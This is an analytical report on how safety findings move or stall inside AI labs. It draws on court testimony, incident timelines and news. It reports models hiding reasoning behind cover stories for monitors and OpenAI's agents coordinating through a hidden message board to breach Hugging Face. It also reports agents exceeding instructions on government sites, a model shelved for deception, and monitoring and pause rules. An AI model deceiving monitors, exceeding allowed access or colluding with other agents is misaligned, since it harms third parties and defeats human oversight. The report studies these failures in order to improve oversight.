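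OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to information flow, because an internal model has no public launch to prompt a formal review.

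Mills also cited sources who said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Better relations between teams would not solve this problem, because a safety team deceived in this way has no finding to share with the product team.

### Lost between teams or overruled

Safety information can fail at four points: a test is not run, a finding does not get through, a finding is softened, or leaders overrule it. The accounts cover some of these failures more than others.

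| Account | Basis | Point of failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati on the exemption | Sworn | Missing test, narrowly avoided | She questioned the exemption and the review went ahead |
| Campbell on GPT-4 in India | Sworn | Missing test | A partner released the model before the review |
| Zilis on ChatGPT | Sworn | Information did not arrive | Directors were not consulted about the launch |
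| Leike on compute | Signed post; anonymous sources | Missing test | The team could not do all the research it had planned |
| Leike on priorities | Signed post | Overruled | Leaders knew his view and chose differently |
| Staff on GPT-4o | Anonymous | Missing test, in part | The team had one week |
| Former employee on silos | Anonymous | Information did not arrive | Staff could not find out what the company had promised |
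| Robinson on launches | Signed essay | Missing test; overruled | The company lacked methods and time, and kept to its approach |
| Staff quoted by Axios | Anonymous | Unclear, perhaps overruled | Leaders had heard the general concern |

Most of these accounts concern tests that people skipped, shortened or lacked the resources to run. Competition inside the company contributed most clearly to the shortage of compute. Pressure from other companies explains the hurried launches at least as well as internal competition does.

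Only two accounts describe information that failed to arrive, and in neither was it meant to pass between a product team and a safety team. The ChatGPT case comes closest to passing the three tests for blaming rivalry, if rivalry includes a contest between a chief executive and a board over control of decisions. The two had opposed interests, and news of the launch did not pass from the chief executive to the board. But a chief executive who dislikes oversight can keep a board uninformed even if no teams are competing. The missing information was also a launch plan, and nobody has produced a test result that the directors should have seen and did not.

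None of the accounts describes a finding being softened on its way to executives. That may mean it seldom happens, but it would also be the hardest failure for an insider to notice. Someone would have to read both the original note and the final slide to see that the meaning had changed, and a tester usually sees only the note, while a chief executive sees only the slide.

### Who speaks and why

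Almost everyone in this record had something to gain or lose. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him, which is hard to reconcile with a simple grudge. Sutskever supported the dismissal, then signed a letter asking for Altman's return because he feared the company would collapse. He still confirmed under oath that he had written the memo. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

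The witnesses for OpenAI had ties too. Achiam testified that he held a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. His later support for Robinson carries some weight because he had spoken for the company in May and may still have had money at risk. 爱范儿 reported that online critics of Robinson demanded that people who resign on grounds of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not settle whether a warning is reliable. A person who still owns shares loses money if a warning hurts the company, while a person who has sold them can be candid or careless without that loss.

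Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention after he resigned. Some commentators thought he was responding to the suspicion that such resignations are part of an organized campaign for regulation. His account could still be honest, although hiring a firm makes the essay's wording less spontaneous.

The people who speak are also a small and unusual sample. Kolter counted 200 or so safety staff in 2026, but only half a dozen critics have been named, and most of the others have said nothing in public. Some may be satisfied, and others may fear for their jobs. OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. Favorable accounts exist but attract less attention. A former engineer wrote in 2025 that many people at OpenAI were building safety systems, that safety mattered more there than critics supposed, and that most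 of the effort went into practical risks.

Hindsight affects some of the accounts more than others. Sutskever wrote his memo before the board acted, and Leike published his criticism when he left, two years before the trial, so later events could not have influenced either statement. The former directors testified more than two years after dismissing Altman, when they had strong reason to remember their grounds for doing so. Robinson wrote after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during testing. He had led the drafting of the safety framework in force at the time, so he knew its weaknesses well and shared some responsibility for them.

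Musk presented himself in court as a defender of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The two were also rivals, and a victory for Musk could have hindered a competitor of his company xAI. Yet without that rivalry, the public might never have heard Murati's account of the exemption. The trial somewhat resembled the economists' model of opposed advocates, in which each side pays to find evidence that the other would prefer to leave alone.

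The testimony has gaps because each side looked for evidence that would help it win a case about a charity's mission and money. Musk's lawyers wanted examples of dishonesty by OpenAI's leaders, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted proof that Musk had known the company's plans for years. Neither side had much reason to find out what happened to ordinary test results as they went from a safety team to a product team.

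## Incident records: warnings that stalled and warnings that stopped a release

AI labs' reports on their own failures often include dates for both the warning and the staff's response, which the testimony about OpenAI seldom did. But outsiders can check a lab's account of a computer system more easily than its account of what its staff knew. Most of the detailed public record again concerns OpenAI.

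### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it praise poor ideas and encourage users' anger and doubts, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of the mistake, says the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

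Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The reporters also wrote that users who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which counted in its favor.

Staff judged on growth and staff judged on the model's behavior had different interests in this case, which meets the first test for blaming rivalry. But the testers' doubts did reach OpenAI's leaders, who overruled them, so the case fails the second test.

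The warning was still at a disadvantage because the testers had an impression, while those favoring release had usage figures. The ethics staff faced a similar problem when they had to express harms as clicks or lost customers. If OpenAI had already built a test for sycophancy, the testers could have supported their warning with a number. The company promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the user data looked good.

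### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many copies of the models were working as agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and, for many tasks, from the internet, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal server that OpenAI later called a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

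| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | No recorded response |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Suspicious network activity came from an ExploitGym run whose agents used a message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5–7 | Incident responders and their leaders | An intruder had administrator control of the shared server | Rebuilt the server; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
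| July 17 | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Incident responders | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | Stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI had more than six weeks after the first observation, two weeks after the June alert and six days after the July 5 response to prevent the breach. It did not learn of its part in the breach until a week after it ended. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

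According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on July 5 did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. This is usually described as a failure to pass on what the late-May team had seen, but the leaders also did not receive a more recent finding from within incident response. On-call responders had identified the message board on June 27, eight days earlier. A poor handover or a closed ticket would be enough to explain why their finding did not reach the leaders, but OpenAI has not explained what happened.

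The response on July 5 was reasonable if the problem was a break-in. Staff took the server offline, removed exposed credentials and told the server software's developer about the flaw the next day. Rebuilding the server incidentally erased the message board. Staff had fixed one way in but had not examined the agents' behavior. Someone who knew that agents had been cooperating against their instructions for six weeks would have had a reason to keep the evaluations stopped even after the server was repaired.

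OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior does not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incidents. As with General Motors' ignition switch, each group saw a different part of the problem. Security staff saw a compromised server, while the late-May team saw agents breaking rules during training.

Some of the information did not exist in June, so even perfect communication between teams could not have passed it on. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI found only in later reviews that cheating had increased during training and that agents had begun to share more serious kinds of unauthorized information.

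In its longer technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), released the same day, it wrote "should have", which admits a mistake rather than only a missed opportunity.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more data. The researchers received more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents had done and reasoned.

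OpenAI set the date range for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the late-May observation. The June 27 alert and the July 5 response fell within that range, but the researchers were studying the agents, and nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. How OpenAI investigated the incident was also out of scope. METR did not see the company's technical report before publication and was not asked to confirm its contents.

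OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

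The investigators could therefore check much of what the agents did, but not what staff had known or told each other. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, so its check was less independent. OpenAI is still almost the only source for who knew about the message board and when.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rules set two 30-minute limits. The first is a target for the monitoring system to notify security and research staff after it detects worrying behavior. The second is for the staff paged by the most severe alerts, which can go out at any hour. These staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

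The second limit reverses the burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to pause a run. On June 27, the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. They had traced the alert to real activity, so they could not have called it false. If the company had rated the alert as severe, the new rule would have meant they were expected to pause the run two weeks before the breach.

The late-May observation is harder to cover because it came from people, not an alarm. For such cases, OpenAI is writing a protocol that will define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may stop a run, notify affected companies or approve a restart. The choice of teams would probably have mattered most on July 7, because a manager who had to approve the restart but had never heard of the message board might well have approved it.

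The rule will also stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff receive 50 severe alerts a month, that one is real, and that they can dismiss 80% of the false ones within half an hour. They would then pause about ten harmless experiments for each dangerous one. Research teams that lose time to these pauses would have a reason to argue for lower severity ratings, which would exempt alerts from the rule without anyone hiding them. Internal competition could therefore matter more under the new rules than it did before, particularly if research teams help set the ratings.

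### The pauses in training

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) connected the pause to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also paused because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

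OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some frontier training after the breach, including some of Astra's. The company held back larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28. By then it had tightened the isolation of its training systems, expanded its monitoring, and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

The two causes are different kinds of evidence about information flow. The breach had already harmed another company, so the halt that followed shows that OpenAI's leaders respond to an accident. The Astra assessment was a warning, because it reached them before release and delayed the model. It came from tests the framework required, including experts' attempts to use the model against well-protected software. OpenAI has not named the team that first raised the concern or the person who ordered the pause, and Altman's public explanation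 of the decision does not establish who argued for it.

Safety staff may have had some influence because they could leave. Axios listed four recent departures, including those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition between labs for staff can strengthen a warning, because a lab that ignores its safety researchers may lose them to another lab.

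OpenAI paused training again on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this. A few days later, OpenAI apologized to Australia and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

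The public learned of these incidents months after they happened. The dates do not show when OpenAI's staff first noticed, so the delay could have been in detecting the behavior, reporting it to leaders or deciding to publish it. Only a delay in reporting it to leaders could be evidence of rivalry between teams.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the model was more prone to deception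 than earlier ones.

*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Jain's group probably ran the tests or at least received the results, since she gave the public explanation, but none of these accounts identifies the team or the person who made the decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that person was probably Altman or a delegate.

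Even with those gaps, this is the clearest recent case of a safety finding stopping a launch. The company gave up an October release in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the staff responsible for those products had an obvious reason to play down the results, but if they tried, they failed. Opposed interests between teams therefore do not always block a finding.

This warning was easier to pass on than the one in late May, partly because it came from a test designed to look for the problem. The company also had a standard for the result, so Jain could say the model had missed it, and a launch date meant somebody had to decide whether to go ahead. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only, so it would never have gone through a release review where someone asked the late-May team what it had seen. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can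 block a model before staff use it.

The timing also helped, because OpenAI had paused training three days earlier, lawmakers were pressuring it, and investors expected it to go public. Similarly, the CIA and FBI shared information unusually widely at the end of 1999, when fear of attacks was high. A lab that listens to its testers in the months after a scandal may listen less once attention has moved elsewhere.

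Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected that it seemed to have made it alone. He argued that a private company should not decide by itself whether a dangerous product reaches the public. If no outsider took part, outsiders also cannot tell how many similar findings the company considered and set aside.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

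Axios distinguished these incidents from OpenAI's because Anthropic's models had not escaped from a closed environment. They had internet access that nobody meant to give them. The people running the tests evidently misunderstood the setup, which is also an information problem, though an ordinary mistake would explain it.

A useful comparison with OpenAI would need to include when each break-in happened, when someone at Anthropic noticed it and when the company's leaders heard. Axios gave the cause of the incidents but none of those dates. The leaders presumably knew about the first incident by July 30, when the company began to disclose the incidents, but it is unclear whether the news took a day or several months to reach them.

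Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The attack may have prompted them to search old test records and find break-ins nobody had known about, which would point to weak monitoring. Alternatively, some staff may already have known and found it harder to keep quiet after the attack, which would point to slow escalation or a reluctance to publish. Either way, the comparison does not yet support ranking Anthropic above or below OpenAI at getting bad news to its leaders.

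### Competition or division of labor

The Hugging Face case comes closest to passing the tests for blaming rivalry. The groups at OpenAI may have had opposed interests, since research staff lose time and compute when a run stops. OpenAI later wrote that its safety measures had caused significant cost and delay to frontier research, so the late-May team may have had something to lose by raising an alarm. But the company has not identified that team, and a safety team with no stake in the run would have had little reason to stay silent.

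The case passes the second test if OpenAI's account is accurate, but the company has not published the message or note in which the late-May team recorded what it saw.

The case fails the third test because several other causes explain the silence at least as well as rivalry does. Division of labor explains why the security staff repaired a server without asking what the agents' behavior meant. Secrecy may have contributed, because few employees used the model mainly responsible. Staff may also have become used to this kind of behavior, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem that it constantly works to fix, so agents leaving notes for each other could have looked like one more example. That would explain both the late-May silence and the June 27 decision better than rivalry does.

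The loss of the June 27 finding is the strongest evidence against rivalry as the explanation. The incident responders' own leaders did not know about the message board, even though the responders had every reason to want them to know.

Internal documents could show where the late-May team posted its observation, who could read it, and whether anyone suggested keeping it from the security team. A message in which someone worried that security would shut down the run would be strong evidence of rivalry, while a post in the team's own channel that nobody forwarded would suggest division of labor. The documents could also show whether the June responders consulted the people running the evaluation, and whether those people argued against stopping it.

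The French experiments suggest another check, comparing how often alarming and routine news gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the security team received 18 of 20 routine notices about server faults but only 6 of 20 observations that could have halted a run. That difference would suggest that staff were holding back news that threatened their work. If the team had received only 7 of the 20 routine notices, the channel would be poor for both kinds of news. The comparison would need care, because staff recognize a server fault more easily than a new kind of misbehavior.

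Some of these documents may become public. Axios reported in August 2026 that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

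## Rival groups under one owner at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google and Meta have each run sibling labs, which are separate AI research groups under the same owner. Similarly, Microsoft built products on its partner OpenAI's models while competing with OpenAI for users. All three companies later reorganized. If rivalry had been holding back safety information, combining the rivals should have released some of it.

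### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google set up its Brain team in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. Brain belonged to Google Research, which invented the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT. DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that people inside Google typically thought DeepMind worked on ideas with no direct use in products.

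The two groups shared some tools. DeepMind used Google's chips, and in 2016 it moved its research to TensorFlow, a software library that Brain had developed. But The Next Web wrote that the two camps had developed an internal rivalry, and The Information reported in March 2023 that they had put aside their grudges to catch up with OpenAI.

DeepMind also wanted more independence from its owner. Its founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company, and later sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relays The Wall Street Journal's 2021 account of how that effort failed. A separate legal structure might have let DeepMind refuse a launch that Google wanted, and might also have made it easier to withhold findings from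 the rest of Google.

Google merged the two groups in April 2023 under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the merger would significantly speed up the company's progress in AI. Google also said the new unit, Google DeepMind, would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Two of Alba and Love's sources said he gave up managing large teams.

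These accounts are good evidence that the two groups competed over status and independence. None of them traces a safety finding from one group to the other or describes one that failed to reach it, so they provide no evidence that the rivalry blocked safety information. Competition for compute continued after the groups merged. The training run that led Google to pause other research took place after the merger, in 2024.

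### The Bard review

The best-documented dispute over safety information at Google concerns Bard, the chatbot it launched in March 2023. ChatGPT's success led Google's leaders to declare a "code red" in December 2022. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, met the responsible innovation group, which reviewed products against Google's AI principles. She told its members they might have to compromise to speed up releases, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness.

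Employees who tried Bard before the launch found serious faults. One wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February another employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking the company not to launch it.

In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled the evaluation. The New York Times reported more specifically that two reviewers tried to stop the launch and that Gennai edited their report to remove the recommendation against it. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints part of the Times article.

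Gennai disputed that she had weakened the review. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms. In her view, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because Bard was only an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

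Both sides could be telling the truth, because a report can gain risks and lose its recommendation in the same edit. The edit softened the finding to the extent that the recommendation gave leaders information that the list of risks did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers list risks for all 50 products they examine in a year and advise against launching three. An executive who receives only the lists cannot tell which three the reviewers thought should not launch. That judgment could inform the executive's decision even if the reviewers had no authority to make it.

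This is closer to a documented case of softening than anything in the accounts from OpenAI. But it is weak evidence of harm from internal competition, because the edit took place inside the review team. Gennai could change the report because she managed the reviewers, and the pressure to launch came from the race with OpenAI. The leaders may also have known about the opposition from the message that thousands of employees had seen. To find out whether the edit mattered, an investigator would need both versions of the report and the leaders' recollections of what they had read.

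Bloomberg's article has better evidence of barriers between groups. Google had isolated the teams working on new AI features, which made it hard for ordinary employees to see everything the company was building. It had also restricted mailing lists and internal channels where staff once voiced doubts. Google said this was to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw it as an attempt to police speech. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for Google Cloud and some sensitive topics. But some staff thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

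### Where Google put its reviewers

Google has since moved its risk and responsibility staff several times.

| Date | Change | Effect on risk and responsibility staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Brain and DeepMind merged | Google Research kept its responsible AI work, outside the new lab |
| Early 2024 | Google split Gennai's team of about 30 | 90% went to trust and safety, a team in the global affairs division that fights abuse of Google's services |
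| April 2024 | Google Research's responsible AI teams joined Google DeepMind | They moved closer to the people building models |
| August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily control of Google DeepMind | None announced with the change |
| September 2026 (planned) | Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 joined global affairs | They left the lab whose models they evaluate |

The 2023 merger removed one boundary but left the people building Gemini in a different division from the teams studying responsible AI in Google Research. A year later, Pichai said in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the responsible AI teams closer to where Google built its models. He expected this to strengthen feedback between models, products and users.

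When Google split up Gennai's team, some people inside the company said nobody had told them how it would handle future reviews under its AI principles, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A company spokesperson declined to explain but called the change a sign of Google's commitment to responsible AI. By then, a council inside Google DeepMind had taken over reviews of Gemini.

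In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees frontier research, Gemini development and the Gemini app teams.

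*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports three engineers' claim that Google was absorbing the lab and reducing its independence. Google replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Gemini 3.5 Pro had already missed three release dates, so the new chief has a strong reason to want launches on time. The engineers blamed the delays on neglect of the model's coding abilities, and Nolan's article does not connect them to a safety finding.

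One of Nolan's examples does concern a member of the safety team, Alex Turner, who resigned in June 2026 over a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. He had argued against it internally for months and tried to win Dean's support. His objection evidently reached people outside his own team, but he could not change the decision.

In late August 2026, news emerged that Google would move its AI responsibility team from DeepMind into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concern that the move could make it harder for the team to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described fears for the team's access and independence. According to a Russian article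 by Darth Sahara, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team tests whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said it would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing resources and its staff numbers. Google said combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over models and products.

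Moving reviewers out of a lab usually makes them more independent of the people who build its models but reduces their access somewhat. In this case their new division, global affairs, has its own reason to prefer good news, because it represents the company to governments. Gennai's team was also in global affairs by early 2024, so Google is partly returning to an earlier arrangement. OpenAI had moved its safety teams in the opposite direction a month before, and critics there also predicted that the teams would lose influence.

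### Meta's labs and its risk reviews

Meta founded FAIR, its oldest AI lab, in 2013. In 2023 the company created a separate generative AI group to turn language models into products. That year The Information reported that Meta research teams building language models had feuded over computing power. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced he was bringing FAIR and the generative AI group closer together.

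The launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 made the rivalry more visible. Meta advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but it had earned the ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from companies. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the generative AI group.

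Test scores of this kind show how a group under pressure may present its own work, although they are not safety information. LeCun had reasons to be critical, since he came from the competing lab and had left Meta to start a company. The head of the generative AI group had denied in 2025 that Meta trained its models on test questions, but that is a different accusation from using several versions. If LeCun is right, the chief executive learned about the problem, or at least reacted to it, only after the public knew. A group that overstates its model's abilities by testing one version and releasing another could overstate its safety results in the same way.

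Zuckerberg put Meta's AI groups into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025. That October, the division cut about 600 jobs, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired team building its main models. The division's leader, Alexandr Wang, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. This can reduce the number of warnings lost between groups, but it can also give fewer people a chance to object.

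Meta's change to its risk reviews bears more directly on safety information. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such changes. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from software, which lists the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

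The company said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new or complex issues, and that it audited the software's decisions. Internal documents seen by NPR showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

This goes further than merging two rival groups because it often removes the second group. Software gives every team the same questions and isn't influenced by friendships, so it avoids some of the problems that ethics staff described in interviews. But it relies on the product team's answers. The team won't report risks it hasn't noticed, and it controls how the questionnaire describes the ones it has. These reviews cover product features in general, so they are only indirect evidence about how Meta tests its most powerful models.

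### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies, but they were unusually dependent on each other. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold products based on its models, and in 2024 Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that only a few Microsoft teams could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models, such as the code and weights, and that some Microsoft researchers complained about this.

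The same article described a safety warning that did reach Microsoft. OpenAI warned the company against rushing to add GPT-4 to its Bing chatbot without more training to reduce inaccurate and strange answers, but Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

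Microsoft received OpenAI's warning and overruled it, so the case fails the second test for blaming rivalry. Competition may still have affected how seriously Microsoft took the warning. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT ten weeks earlier, and a delay to Bing would have left ChatGPT with less competition. Microsoft could therefore have suspected a commercial motive even if the warning was sincere. OpenAI also had a reason to be sincere, because a badly behaved Bing would reflect on the model it had supplied. Microsoft had already released a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board's review.

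According to the article that Communications Today reprinted, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had also raised concerns, ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard. They wrote in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The existence of these documents does not establish which executives read them.

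The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles to particular designs. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. An executive told staff at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a central office that set its rules for responsible AI and said it was investing more in the field.

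### The case for and against merging

Merging rival groups may give people fewer reasons to hide things from each other. They share logs, managers and a launch date, and a tester can ask an engineer for help without negotiating between divisions. Merged labs may also stop benefiting from keeping each other uninformed, much as the two drug companies in Gentzkow and Kamenica's example would have published if they had colluded.

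The case against merging the groups is that if the merged group's leaders want to launch, nobody of equal standing has a competing model, a separate budget and a reason to look for faults. Staff who disagree with their managers also can no longer move to another lab under the same owner.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how well findings passed between the groups before they merged. In an invented example, the group building a model finds 60% of its serious flaws, and a sibling lab testing the same model finds 60% of the flaws the builders missed. If all the sibling's findings reached the builders, the company would catch 84% of the flaws. If only half did, it would catch 72%. If a merged group would find 75% because of better access, separate labs would do better only if more than 62.5% of the sibling's findings reached the builders.

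The sibling lab must also look for different problems than the builders do. If it used similar tests and found only 30% of what the builders missed, the separate labs could catch at most 72% even with perfect communication, and the merged group would always do better. The accounts of Brain and DeepMind do not describe either group testing the other's models before a launch, so the merger may have removed the possibility of such testing rather than a check Google was using.

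Comparing Google before and after its 2023 merger cannot isolate the merger's effect, because ChatGPT had launched five months earlier. Shorter tests or ignored warnings after the merger could be due to competition between companies. The transfer of the AI responsibility team offers a somewhat better comparison, since many of the same people would evaluate Gemini models first from inside the lab and then from outside it. Google could check how many days before each launch the team received the final model and how many of its recommendations the lab followed. However, the lab got a new leader a month before the transfer, and he might have treated the team differently even if it had stayed.

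## Safety boards, release gates and reporting lines

Companies have three main ways of getting a finding past a group that would rather not hear it. A release gate blocks a launch until someone has looked at the test results. A safety board or council puts the finding in front of people with more authority than the team that wants to launch. An independent reporting line has reviewers answer to someone other than the head of the work they review, which protects them from losing pay or promotion over an unwelcome result. How well any of these works depends on who chooses the reviewers, what they see and who can overrule them.

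The table covers the main bodies at three labs. Its entries for Anthropic follow the company's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it receives | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards | Advises; the chief executive decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Reports it asks for | Can halt a release |
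| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The company | Test reports and staff complaints about breaches | Decides with the chief executive |
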